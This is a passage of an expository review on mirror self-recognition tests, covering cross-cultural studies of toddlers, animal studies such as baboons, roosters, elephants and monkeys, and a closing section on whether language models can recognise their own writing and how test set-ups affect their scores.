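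Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin stuck vibrating discs on infants' faces. The same discs could be used to test whether older children are reluctant to touch their faces. A child can feel the disc, so she does not need the mirror to find it, and she reaches for it with the same movement as in the mark test. If a five-year-old pulls a buzzing disc off her forehead in front of a mirror and a group of adults, she does not believe that touching her face is forbidden there. If she still ignores a sticker that does not vibrate in the same place, indifference or a failure to recognise herself would be a better explanation than obedience.

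Researchers could learn more by giving the child a sticker, then the disc, then another sticker, all within an hour. Some of the children who ignored the first sticker might remove the second after discovering that nobody minded when they took off the disc. An hour is too short for a child to develop self-recognition, so these children would most likely have recognised themselves from the start. A second group could get the two stickers with the same wait between them but no disc, to show how many children change their behaviour merely because they have got used to the mirror.

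## Tests of self-awareness that use no mirror

All of those tests would still involve putting something on a child's face and standing her in front of a mirror. Some psychologists have instead looked for tasks in which a child shows, without seeing her reflection, that she can think of herself as an object. The best-known task uses a toy trolley, and infants in a Zambian village did better at it than infants in a Scottish city.

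### A trolley that will not move

The idea goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched his 18-month-old daughter try to pick up a rag while standing on it. She did not seem to understand that her weight was holding it down, but soon afterwards she solved the problem by stepping off. Later experimenters had infants try to pick up a mat they were standing on and found that they tended to succeed at around 18 months, when about half of Western toddlers pass the mark test.

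In *The development of body self-awareness*, Moore, Mealiea and colleagues (2007) built a version, now called the body-as-obstacle task, that is harder to solve by trial and error. The child stands on a mat fixed to the axle of a toy shopping trolley, and an adult encourages her to push the trolley to her mother. The trolley won't move while she is standing on the mat, so to pass she has to step off and move it from the side or the front.

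Ross and colleagues summarise the evidence that this task measures awareness of one's own body. More 21-month-olds than 15-month-olds realised that they had to step off the mat. When a heavy object lay on the mat instead of the child, the two ages did equally well, so the younger infants could evidently work out that a weight was blocking the trolley and had trouble only when the weight was their own. The heavy object is a good control because it replaces the child's body while the trolley, mat and goal stay the same. Passing the mark test was also associated with success in the version with the child's own weight, but not with success in the version with the heavy object.

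The link between the trolley task and the mark test was only moderate. Moore's team suggested that the mark test requires a child to know that she has a particular appearance, while the trolley task requires her to know that she is an object like any other, whose weight affects things around it. Dale and Plotnik, in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, recommend tasks like the trolley one partly because the subject need not recognise an image or want to investigate a mark.

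A child might still step off the mat because she has given up, and then find that the trolley rolls. The best check on this comes from *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle* (Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues, 2021), in which owners asked their dogs to hand over a toy while the dogs stood on a mat. On the first try, 27 of 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, and 14 of 32 left when the toy was attached to the ground, where moving off didn't help. The dogs seem to have understood something about their own weight, but nearly half would have left the mat anyway. With infants, a trolley with a hidden brake would show how many step off even when doing so doesn't free the trolley.

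### Zambia, Scotland and Turkey

Ross and colleagues suspected that the mark test favours children who grow up thinking of themselves as separate individuals, because the child sees her own appearance and must respond to it without being asked. In the trolley task, by contrast, an adult asks the child to bring something to another person. The researchers therefore expected infants from interdependent cultures, which define a person mainly through relations with others, to do better on the trolley task than on the mark test.

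The researchers tested 86 walking infants aged 15 to 18 months: 33 from Ikelenge in rural Zambia, 31 from Dundee and 22 from Istanbul. Each mother first played with her child using stacking cups, and the researchers coded 90 seconds of the play for distal and proximal parenting. Mother and child then played at the mirror, and the child tried out the trolley without the mat. The children took the mark test after the obstacle task and passed if they touched within two centimetres of the sticker.

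The article shows its pass rates in a graph, and Jarrett (2016), in *Cross-cultural studies of toddler self-awareness have been using an unfair test*, gives them as percentages:

| | Zambia | Scotland | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the mark test | 15% | 47% | 41% |
| Passed the obstacle task | 50% | 23% | 57% |
| Would not approach the trolley | 9 of 33 | 1 of 31 | 1 of 22 |
| Mother's phrases in 90 seconds | 7.8 | 31.9 | 19.5 |
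| Phrases telling the child what to do | 91% | 27% | 57% |
| Intervals with body contact (of 18) | 14.6 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Intervals in which the mother guided the child's actions by hand (of 18) | 9.9 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

The Turkish infants performed like the Scottish infants on the mirror test and like the Zambian infants on the trolley task. Ross and colleagues had named this as one possible outcome for a culture that values both independence and close ties. The infants in Istanbul did well on both tasks, so doing well on one does not necessarily mean doing poorly on the other.

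The Zambian pass rate of 50 per cent excludes nine infants who refused to approach the trolley. None of the Zambian infants had played with such a toy before, whereas about half of the other infants had. Counting all nine as passes would raise the rate to 64 per cent, but counting them all as failures would lower it to 36 per cent, and its lead over the Scottish rate could then be due to chance. Refusals hardly affect the Turkish infants' lead over the Scots, so the strongest evidence that another group can outperform the Scots comes from the Turkish sample, which was drawn from a big city.

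All nine of these infants took the mark test, however. A toddler too wary to approach a toy is unlikely to reach for a sticker in front of a stranger, and a Scottish visitor with a local guide tested the Zambian infants, while local researchers tested the other two groups. But even if none of the nine touched the mark, the pass rate among the other 24 Zambians would be 21 per cent, still less than half the Scottish rate. Wariness strong enough to keep a child away from the trolley therefore explains only a little of the difference in mark test results, though milder wariness might affect more children.

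Scoring was also less certain for the obstacle task than for the mark test. Each country had its own scorer, and when the first author checked a fifth of the recordings, agreement on the obstacle task was only moderate. Some infants had slipped a foot off the mat, apparently by accident, while trying to move the trolley. The researchers then agreed to count this as a failure, which is sensible, but scorers had to judge whether a toddler moved on purpose, and they may have been stricter in some countries than in others.

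### Does each task suit a different kind of self?

Ross and colleagues interpret the results as evidence for two perspectives on the self. In their view, distal parenting keeps the child's goals separate from her mother's, because the child can ignore what her mother says. The child comes to experience herself as a separate agent, which helps her pass the mirror test. When a mother moves the child's hands for her, the child's actions become part of the mother's goals, and the child comes to experience herself in relation to others.

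Some of the parenting results support this. Infants whose mothers talked more were more likely to pass the mark test (a correlation of 0.25) and less likely to pass the obstacle task (−0.27). Infants whose mothers gave more instructions, verbally or by hand, were less likely to pass the mark test. These relationships are weak, since a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation. The calculation also pooled all three countries, so any other difference between Dundee and Ikelenge could produce the correlation.

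The theory's claim about proximal parenting has less support. Neither body contact nor guiding by hand was related to success on the trolley task. The Turkish mothers touched their infants far less than the Scottish mothers did, yet their infants did best of all on the task.

The researchers then asked whether parenting could account for the differences between countries. Country alone predicted about 14 per cent of the variation in mark test results and 16 per cent on the obstacle task. Adding the parenting measures raised these figures to 19 and 23 per cent, but no single measure contributed significantly once country was in the model. Ninety seconds with stacking cups is a small sample of a child's experience, and Ross and colleagues argue that a culture influences children in many more ways than their few measures could capture.

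They also report that living in a culture that values autonomy predicted success at the mirror, and living in one that values relatedness predicted success with the trolley. This analysis doesn't directly support the theory, because the "autonomy" variable only separated the Zambians from everyone else, and the "relatedness" variable only separated the Scots. It therefore just repeats that the Zambians did worse at the mirror and the Scots did worse with the trolley. The two variables could equally represent whether a child lived in a village and whether a child lived in Scotland.

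Mothers' answers about their values may be a better predictor of passing than films of the mothers. In Kärtner's study, average pass rates followed the split between city and village, but individual mothers' goals predicted passing better than where they lived, according to Ross and colleagues. The Brazilian study described earlier found no such link, so this question is also unsettled.

Other explanations for the Zambian pattern are at least as simple. Over 90 per cent of the Scottish and Turkish infants regularly played with mirrors, compared with 15 per cent of the Zambians. Ross and colleagues doubt that this matters, citing the Bedouin result and studies in which repeated mark tests did not lead infants to recognise themselves earlier, even those who began with very little mirror experience. They cite, among other work, the published version of Edison's research, but her thesis drew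 the opposite conclusion about practice. They also checked whether earlier walking explained the Zambians' success with the trolley, and found no link between early walking and passing.

Willingness to follow a request is harder to rule out as an explanation. Ross and colleagues think the Zambian and Turkish infants most likely did so well because the trolley task has a social goal, taking something to the mother. A child who is used to doing what adults ask might keep working at the trolley after a Scottish toddler has lost interest, and so pass more often because she tries harder, whatever her level of self-awareness. Moore's version with a heavy object on the mat, which Ross and colleagues did not include, could test this, because an obedient child should also persist when the obstacle is a sandbag. If the Zambian infants did better than the Scottish infants only when their own bodies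 were in the way, the case for a difference in self-awareness would be much stronger.

### What success with the trolley means for failure at the mirror

The obstacle task results probably do not show that the Zambian infants who left the sticker alone had recognised themselves in the mirror, although Jarrett calls the mark test unfair in the headline. Twelve Zambians passed the obstacle task and five passed the mark test, so at least seven solved the trolley problem but failed the mark test. There are good reasons to think that solving the trolley problem does not require mirror self-recognition, so these seven were not necessarily false negatives.

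Among the 74 infants in Ross's sample who completed both the mirror and trolley tasks, those who passed one were no more likely than the rest to pass the other, and there was no significant link within any of the three countries. The groups of 21 to 29 infants were too small to reveal a modest link, but the whole sample would probably have shown one as large as Moore's "moderate" correlation. Moore's infants also varied more in age, which may have inflated that correlation, as it may have done in Vanuatu. Since the trolley task did not predict how Scottish infants would do at the mirror, it can hardly be used to judge what Zambian infants know about their reflections.

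Fourteen Scottish infants passed the mark test but only seven passed the trolley obstacle task, so at least seven passed the first without passing the second. Those infants probably had one aspect of self-awareness and not the other, or had both and failed the obstacle task for some reason such as boredom. It is less plausible that they had no idea of themselves and touched the sticker by luck. Treating the obstacle task as the true measure of self-awareness would mean judging Scottish infants to be behind, which is no better justified than judging Zambian infants to be behind because of their mark test results.

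Research on animals also separates the two abilities. Lenkei's dogs solved their version of the task, although dogs fail the mark test. In *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees and Gorillas in Two Self‐Awareness Tasks*, Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025) found that chimpanzees and gorillas did equally well when their own weight was in the way, though only some chimpanzees showed signs of recognising themselves in a mirror. An individual ape's result on one task did not predict its result on the other. Animals are an uncertain guide to toddlers, but these results show that knowing what one's body weighs down does not require thinking "that's me" about something seen from outside, as Boyle describes.

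Half of the Zambian infants who tried the trolley task could take their own bodies into account while solving a problem, at an age when Western infants are only beginning to. This is evidence against the idea that slow general development explains the Zambian infants' 15 per cent pass rate on the mirror test. It leaves open whether the remaining difference comes from recognition or from reluctance. To find out, researchers could have an adult ask infants who pass the trolley task but fail the mirror test to clean their faces at the mirror. If these infants do so far more often when asked than infants who fail both tasks, the trolley task would help to identify false negatives on the mirror test.

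### Questionnaires, stickers and memory

The obstacle task is one of the few alternatives to the mark test that researchers have used in a village outside the West. Among the others, Petrović's team recorded embarrassment and grooming in Vanuatu, and Kärtner has compared children's use of personal pronouns across cultures. Three more measures don't require a mirror or touching a mark, but researchers have so far tested them mainly on children in Europe.

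The first is a questionnaire for caregivers, which Josephine Ross has used since leading the three-country study. Its four parts cover how the child describes and evaluates herself, whether she recognises herself, how she reacts emotionally to having done something wrong, and how autonomous she is. In *The me beyond the mirror* (2025), the caregivers of 199 children aged 14 to 54 months answered it through an online research platform. Older children scored higher, as did those who played pretend more, imitated more, controlled themselves better and were more helpful to others. These characteristics, together with attachment and the demands children made on their caregivers, accounted for over 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

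A caregiver has seen the child in many situations, so a child's brief shyness in front of a visitor affects the answers less. But the same person answered the questions about the self and those about play and helpfulness, and a parent who thinks highly of her child may give generous answers to both. Children with strong attachment bonds also scored higher on the questionnaire, whereas the American infants mentioned earlier passed the mark test sooner if they were insecurely attached. The questionnaire and the mark test may therefore measure somewhat different things.

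*Who Am I?* (2024) followed 74 children aged 14 to 36 months over three months. Children with higher scores at the start tended to be more helpful and considerate later, but nothing measured at the start strongly predicted growth in the scores. The article describes the sample as Western and calls for research on other cultures. That research would first have to address the part on autonomy, because a low score might reflect good manners in a community where parents do not want two-year-olds to insist on doing things their own way.

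In the sticker experiment mentioned earlier, Kampis and colleagues tested 102 Danish infants. Each saw a sticker on a parent's cheek or forehead, without having seen it put there, and then received a sticker of their own. Fifty put it on their own cheek or forehead, and all fifty matched their parent's placement. They could not see their own faces and had no action to copy, so they must have known how the parts of another person's face correspond to their own.

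Eighty per cent of the infants who matched their parent also passed a mark test, compared with 62 per cent of the others. This is statistically weak evidence of a link, and the mark test in this study also counted verbal responses as passes. Eight infants placed the sticker correctly but failed at the mirror. Poor aim is an unlikely explanation for their failure, because they could find a spot on their faces by hand without seeing it.

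The sticker test has much the same weakness as the mark test it would replace. About half the infants put the sticker somewhere else, and the proportion who matched did not rise with age, although self-recognition does. Kampis and colleagues think many infants were not motivated to look like their parent. That motivation could easily vary between cultures. If children in some communities learn early not to look different, as Mitchell suggested, they might be keener than Danish infants to match, and would then score higher for a reason unrelated to what they know about their faces.

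Memory tests avoid the problem of motivation better, because the child only has to look. In *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, 73 Danish infants of about 18 months watched an experimenter present 16 unfamiliar objects, assigning them alternately to the child and to a puppet called Sven. The infants then saw each object on a screen beside a slightly altered version, while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. If they looked consistently longer at the original, they must have remembered it.

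Infants who had passed the mark test tended to remember their own objects better than Sven's, just as adults better remember things connected with themselves. Those who had failed remembered only Sven's. The two groups did not differ in age or in a measure of self-control. The passers' memory for their own objects was shaky, but a second experiment with 82 German-speaking children aged 20 to 40 months found a clearer advantage for the children's own objects. The researchers relied on parents to confirm that these older children recognised themselves.

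The Danish result also suggests that infants in Copenhagen who fail the mark test at 18 months tend to have a less developed idea of themselves. If most of the infants who left the mark alone had recognised themselves but not cared about it, their memory should have resembled that of the passers. Instead, it was skewed in the opposite direction. Some of them may still have been false negatives, since the finding concerns group averages.

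The same comparison would be valuable in Vanuatu or Kenya because even children who wait for permission to touch a sticker can look at pictures without it. If Kenyan four-year-olds who ignored the mark remembered their own objects best, that would support the compliance account, though the same result would be expected if they were indifferent to the mark. If toddlers in Vanuatu remembered only the puppet's objects, that would be evidence for a real delay. Researchers would need dozens of children in each place because the differences in looking were small. Among the Danish infants who had failed the mark test, the spread between individuals was nearly three times the average preference for Sven's familiar objects. Researchers would also have to make sure that "this toy is for you" means the same to a child who shares everything with her siblings and cousins as it does to a child in Copenhagen.

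## Animals that fail the mark test

Citing their Kenyan results, Broesch and colleagues warned that researchers should examine negative results in monkeys as critically as those in children. A species may fail because few of its members recognise themselves (a low *p* in the pass-rate formula) or because the members that recognise themselves seldom touch the mark (a low *s*). Researchers have measured something close to *s* in some animals.

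### Baboons and a laser dot

In *Wild recognition*, Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025) tested wild chacma baboons in Namibia. They fixed two half-metre mirrors near where two troops drank. An experimenter standing 5 to 10 metres away marked the baboons with a red or green dot from a laser pointer instead of catching and painting them.

| Position of the dot | Tests | Tests in which the baboon touched it |
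|---|---|---|
| Hand or foot, in plain view | 123 | 79 (64%) |
| Cheek or ear, no mirror | 103 | 1 |
| Cheek or ear, baboon looking into the mirror | 135 | 1 |

The dots in plain view give an estimate of 0.64 for *s*. If every baboon recognised itself and was as ready to touch its cheek as its hand, about 87 of the 135 mirror tests should have produced a touch. Only one did, which is about what accidental touching would produce, since the tests without a mirror also produced one. Even counting each of the 51 animals in the mirror tests only once and allowing for chance, no more than about one in six could have recognised itself if *s* was really 0.64. Most of the mirror tests were on males, which touched the visible dots more than females did, so the baboons at the mirror were, if anything, keener than average to touch a dot.

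The estimate assumes that *s* is the same at the mirror as away from it. Ahmad and colleagues give two reasons why it might not be. The mirror may have fascinated the baboons so much that they ignored the dot, and nobody checked whether they could see the dot in the reflection. Testing more baboons would not solve either problem. If the dot was invisible in the mirror, *s* was zero there for all of them, so 135 failures are no more informative than one.

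The baboons also had little time to learn about mirrors. They had typically spent 15 minutes in front of one before a mirror test, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had ten days. Wild chimpanzees with access to a large mirror for three years didn't show signs of self-recognition either, although captive chimpanzees have, so something about life in the wild may keep animals from passing. Still, the baboons seemed to learn how the mirror worked. Some were startled when they saw a more dominant baboon approaching in it, then looked over their shoulders to check.

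*A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues, 2022) avoided several of these problems in its tests of ten ravens and six azure-winged magpies. The researchers used food colouring, offered each bird at least four hours with the mirror, and also put marks on the belly or wings, where the birds could see them directly. When some of the magpies ignored red marks, the researchers tried other colours. The birds typically responded to a directly visible mark within about half a minute, but none responded to a mark on the head or throat that they could see only in the mirror.

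### Roosters and a passing hawk

Nobody has a comparable estimate of *s* for chickens. Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2023), in *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*, put pink powder below the beaks of 18 roosters but did not test how the birds responded to powder they could see directly. Roosters preen a lot, so they touched the area below the beak in every condition. That area received 21 per cent of their touches to the body with a mirror and pink powder, and 16 to 17 per cent in the three control conditions. Chance could easily produce this difference, so the roosters failed.

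The researchers had also given these birds, along with 50 others, a test based on roosters' natural behavior. A rooster that sees a hawk tends to give an alarm call if other chickens are around and to keep quiet if it is alone. The researchers placed each rooster in one half of a box and projected a hawk's silhouette flying across the ceiling three times. The 58 birds tested in all three main conditions averaged 0.29 calls when alone, 0.43 in front of a mirror and 1.33 when they could see another rooster. Hiding a second rooster behind the mirror made little difference, so the sound and smell of another bird were not enough to trigger the calls.

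The roosters therefore treated their reflections differently from how they treated other birds, which the mark test had given no reason to expect. Hillemacher and colleagues think the roosters may have recognised themselves, but concede that they may have seen a strange bird behaving abnormally. Anderson and Gallup (2011) raise the same point about monkeys in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* A reflection only copies the viewer, so an animal should respond to it differently from how it responds to a real companion, whether or not it recognises itself.

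The alarm test suits chickens better than the mark test does, but a bird can pass it without recognizing itself. A useful control would be a stranger that seems as odd as the reflection, such as a video of a rooster that ignores the bird being tested. If roosters warned the stranger but stayed quiet at the mirror, the reflection's oddness would be a poor explanation for their silence.

Researchers have adapted the mark test to dolphins without changing it as much. In *Through the looking glass*, Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022) put dye around both eyes of four dolphins, yellow on one side and transparent on the other, and recorded which eye each animal turned to the mirror. The dolphins usually showed the mirror their right side because of the direction they swam, but they usually showed their left side when the yellow dye was there. A dolphin that mistook its reflection for another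 dolphin might also have turned that way to watch the yellow dye. However, two of the dolphins could see each other through a net, and they did not look longer at a companion with yellow dye than at one with transparent dye.

### One elephant out of three

*Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss, 2006) describes a test of three adult females at the Bronx Zoo: Happy, Maxine and Patty. Two elephants had failed an earlier experiment, which used a fairly small mirror that they could not reach with their trunks. Plotnik's team installed one almost two and a half metres square that the elephants could touch. All three seemed to use it to examine themselves. Maxine, for example, put the tip of her trunk in her mouth in front of the mirror and on another occasion pulled her ear towards it.

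Keepers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other, to control for the feel and smell of the paint. During or soon after her visits to the mirror, Happy touched her head 12 times on or near the white cross and never near the invisible one. Maxine and Patty touched neither. Happy did not touch the mark when researchers retested her over the following days, and none of the three touched it two months later.

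If Plotnik and colleagues had tested only Maxine and Patty, they would have reported that elephants fail. Suppose that all elephants recognise themselves but only a third touch the mark the first time they are tested. Both elephants would then fail in four out of nine experiments that tested two, so a failure by two animals is very weak evidence about the species. Plotnik and colleagues point out that in some studies fewer than half of chimpanzees pass.

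They also suggest why an elephant might ignore the paint. Elephants throw dust over themselves and bathe in mud, so a small patch of paint may not matter to them. Apes lose interest in a mark within minutes, apparently once they find that it doesn't matter, so repeated tests can lower *s*. Edison's toddlers instead passed more consistently as the visits went on, but they were also getting older.

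Results for gorillas vary too. Suarez and Gallup's four gorillas ignored the marks on their faces, but two of the four gorillas in a study by Lethmate showed self-recognition. *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, a review, lists 15 studies that used a mark test, none with more than six animals.

### Rhesus monkeys with implants

Some rhesus monkeys failed the mark test but seemed to use mirrors to look at themselves. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) describes monkeys that had acrylic blocks attached to their skulls for brain research. Two of them held small mirrors at an angle and groomed the skin around their implants, but both ignored the dye on their faces in a standard mark test.

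The team then filmed five monkeys with mirrors and with the same mirrors covered in black plastic. When the small mirror was uncovered, the monkeys looked at it about three times as often, and looked at it while touching body parts they could not see directly about nine times as often. The extra looking can explain only part of the increase in touching. The monkeys also moved into positions that let them see their genitals in the mirror. The researchers first noticed this in one monkey after surgeons had temporarily removed his implant. He kept using the mirror, but began inspecting his genitals instead of grooming the top of his head.

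Rajala and colleagues suggest that the implant worked as a "super mark". The monkeys had grown up with mirrors, but those without implants were not seen using them in this way. Many monkeys avoid eye contact, so perhaps they avoided looking at the face in the mirror, or perhaps they were not interested in it until their bodies changed dramatically. On this view, *s* is close to zero for a spot of dye and much higher for a block of acrylic.

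Anderson and Gallup object that the monkeys could feel the implants, whereas a proper mark test uses a mark the animal can't feel. They also note that there are no figures on how often the monkeys handled the implants while looking elsewhere. The comparison with the covered mirror only partly answers this, because the researchers counted touches made while the monkey was looking at the mirror. The monkeys could have been handling their implants for much of the day and sometimes happened to look at the mirror as well. This explains the genital inspection less well, because the monkeys positioned their bodies or the mirror to get a view.

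Anderson and Gallup propose removing the implants, letting the wounds heal and repeating the mark test. They think a failure would refute the claim that the monkeys had learned to recognise themselves. That follows only if a monkey that recognised itself would care about the dye, which the two sides dispute. In The Scientist's *Are monkeys self-aware?*, Gallup argues that a mark noticeable on a monkey's arm should be just as noticeable on its face. Rhesus monkeys do investigate dye on body parts they can see, so they are not simply indifferent to it. But a monkey can inspect its arm without making eye contact, which is hard to avoid when it inspects its face in a mirror.

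### Could apes pass by chance?

Heyes questions the passes as well as the failures. She points out that Gallup always tested the chimpanzees without the mirror first and then with it, when they had recovered a little more from the anaesthetic. Chimpanzees often touch their faces, so they might have touched the marked places more as they woke up, without having noticed anything in the mirror.

Later experiments give this objection some support because they found much smaller effects than the 25-fold increase that Gallup first reported. In one, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times without a mirror and 3.9 times with one, and the numbers varied greatly between animals. In another, only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more with a mirror.

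If Heyes is right, apes may pass more often than monkeys because they have a higher *f*, the chance of touching the mark without recognising oneself. In one comparison, chimpanzees touched their faces 6.1 times in five minutes and monkeys 0.3 times. Another study, of a different monkey species, recorded 4.2 touches, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Gallup and his colleagues reply that the chimpanzees had apparently recovered from the anaesthetic before testing began. Gallup's chimpanzees without mirror experience are also evidence against the anaesthetic explanation, because they went through the same marking procedure and never touched the marks. Heyes considers that control inadequate. Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues defended the original interpretation again in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors* (1997). Gallup's side also relies on apes' behaviour before marking, such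 as picking their teeth in front of the mirror. Heyes answers that an observer can see where an animal is facing but not whether the mirror is guiding its hand.

She does not claim that apes lack the ability, and she expected good evidence for it to emerge. She proposed comparing touches to a marked ear and eyebrow with touches to the unmarked ones, with and without a mirror, while no observer is in the room. A chimpanzee that uses the mirror should prefer the marked side only when the mirror is there. The elephant experiment came close to this design. It had a real and a sham mark on opposite sides of the head, and the keepers used no anaesthetic, so sleepiness can't explain why Happy touched one side 12 times and the other not at all. However, the team did not test her with a white cross and no mirror.

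Some crows and their relatives may pass because they feel the mark. In the studies that Vanhooland and colleagues list, all seven birds that passed wore stickers, and none of the 42 birds marked with dye, chalk or powder passed. The studies used different species, so this comparison is loose. Attempts to repeat the positive results have also failed. Two of five Eurasian magpies passed in the first study, but none of eight did in a later one. Four of six Indian house crows passed at first, and then none of five.

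### When repeated failure counts as evidence

Anderson and Gallup think monkeys have failed often enough, under good enough conditions, to show that they lack the capacity. Researchers have given monkeys mirrors early in life and for long periods, tested them in pairs and groups, let them handle the mirrors, and angled the glass so they did not have to meet their own gaze. One team trained capuchin monkeys to touch marks on parts of their bodies they could see. When the marks were only on their faces, the monkeys still did not use the mirror to find them. The training should have raised *s*, so a low *s* is a less plausible reason for the failure.

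Rhesus monkeys with years of mirror experience had largely stopped responding to their reflections, but they briefly began threatening them again when researchers moved the mirror to another side of the cage. This is better evidence against self-recognition than an untouched mark, because an animal that recognises itself might leave a mark alone but has no reason to threaten its own image.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from rhesus monkeys trained with a laser spot they could both feel and see in a mirror. These monkeys later passed the mark test and, without prompting, used mirrors to groom under their chins and inspect their genitals. The training may have created the ability or only given the monkeys a way to show it, much like the practice with vibrating discs in human infants. Either way, earlier failures by untrained rhesus monkeys did not show what the species can learn.

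A failure is informative only if an animal that recognised itself would probably have passed. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that all the baboons recognise themselves. If *s* is 0.64, one failure lowers this confidence to 76 per cent, and failures by five different baboons lower it to 5 per cent. If the mirror distracts the baboons enough to reduce *s* to 0.1, the same five failures lower the confidence only to 84 per cent.

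Researchers therefore need to know *s* at the mirror itself. While an animal sits in front of the mirror, they could mark its arm where it can see the mark directly, so that any distraction would affect its response to this mark too. They should also confirm that the face mark is visible in the reflection and give the animals enough time to learn how mirrors work. Testing many animals once is more useful than testing a few repeatedly, because interest in the mark fades.

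Ahmad and colleagues suggest trying their laser test on wild and captive chimpanzees, which are more likely than baboons to pass. If captive chimpanzees in front of a mirror touched the dot on their faces, it would be less likely that the baboons failed because they couldn't see the dot.

### Where the comparison with children breaks down

The baboons touched the mark in 0.7 per cent of mirror tests, and 2.4 per cent of the Kenyan children touched it, but these similar rates probably have different causes. A low *s* is the likely reason for the older Kenyan children's result. For the baboons, a low *p* is more likely, because they readily touched marks that they could see and there is no comparable reason to expect self-recognition in them.

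Hillemacher and colleagues cite the Kenyan children as evidence that methods and motivation can produce false negatives. That is a good reason to distrust a rooster's failure, but it does not make self-recognition in roosters more likely. The compliance account of the children's failures depends on what a child thinks adults allow, and nothing suggests that wild baboons have such expectations about a person with a laser pointer. Baboons pay close attention to rank, but low-ranking baboons touched the visible dots about as often as high-ranking ones.

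The closest parallel to obedience in animals is training by people. Zoo dolphins learn to stay still while a trainer handles them, and the ravens learned to let an experimenter touch them with a brush. A trained animal could conceivably also learn to leave alone whatever a person puts on it. The ravens had not learned this, since they responded strongly to the paint they could see.

A visible mark is a better control for most animals than for children. A baboon that cares about a dot on its hand has no obvious social reason to ignore one on its cheek, but a child might. However, researchers can tell a child that she may take the sticker off and see whether she does.

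## AI systems that fail tests of self-recognition

A language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, has no face to mark. Researchers usually test whether it recognises its own work by showing it a piece of writing and asking whether it is the author. Many models fail, and as when children and baboons fail the mirror test, the reason is not obvious.

### Competence and performance

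*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to such failures. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, babies' clumsy hands hide what they know about gravity. They drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface.

Firestone recommends comparing people and machines under similar constraints. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, a program that labels a patch of visual noise "armadillo" may have had to choose from a fixed list. Researchers should give people the same list before concluding that people and the program see differently.

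A fairer test can also confirm that a capacity is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which is much better evidence about whether chimpanzees can learn language than their inability to speak.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply this distinction unevenly to language models. They readily doubt that a success shows competence but seldom doubt that a failure shows its absence. One of the authors' own examples is the mirror test, which an animal may fail because it does not care about the mark. For language models they describe three kinds of obstacle:

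- the task demands something besides the capacity in question;
- the model gets too little computation to work out the answer;
- another process inside the model interferes.

A demand of the first kind must make performance worse and be conceptually separate from the capacity being tested. It can be hard to tell whether a demand meets the second condition. Some models that solved analogies between strings of letters did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. One team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, and another replied that the new task required counting, which the models did badly. Whether the failure is evidence that the models lack this ability depends on whether counting is part of it.

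Conversely, a model trained on human text can pass these tests without being able to recognize itself, by talking as a self-aware person would. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) warns that people may then mistake their own reflection for a mind.

### How much the set-up can matter

Hu and Frank (2024) ran an early experiment on auxiliary task demands in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. For each ability, they compared a more demanding test with a less demanding one.

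In the demanding version of the grammar test, for instance, the researchers asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical. In the easier version, they only checked to which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. They compared the same two methods for predicting the last word of a passage. For analogies and trick arithmetic problems, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose between given answers.

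Models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This effect of size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, though only just for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the trick problems. The Pythia family of models did not fit the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the easier tests. They had expected both results because research on children had found that extra demands hide the abilities of the youngest most.

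These were small models without any training as assistants, and each question about words or grammar had only one wording. Later work has found that the set-up still matters for more capable systems. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a 2025 model that can repeat an internal calculation more or fewer times before answering. Changing only the number of repetitions changed its answer when it was given a sentence about glow sticks that did not fit into jars and had to choose which were too big. It wrongly chose "jars" after a few repetitions and correctly chose "glow sticks" after more.

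A test's set-up can greatly affect the score of even one of the strongest models of 2026. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up, used for every company's models, and came close to a perfect score with a custom one.

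ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar games, not self-awareness, but it shows how far a model's score can fall below what the model can do in other conditions, such as with a custom set-up. The scores alone do not show whether that set-up removes an irrelevant obstacle or does part of the task for the model.

### Can a language model pick out its own writing?

Studies from 2024 disagreed about whether language models can recognise their own text. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one found some ability, another found that models just picked the best answer, and a third found clear success in only some models. *Style, Not Self* (2026) gives the best-known positive result, 73.5 per cent for GPT-4 without special training.

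*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI models generally failed to recognise their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, and every model then judged all the texts. When the models had to pick the author from a list of the ten, they were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time on average, about as often as by guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40 per cent of the texts.

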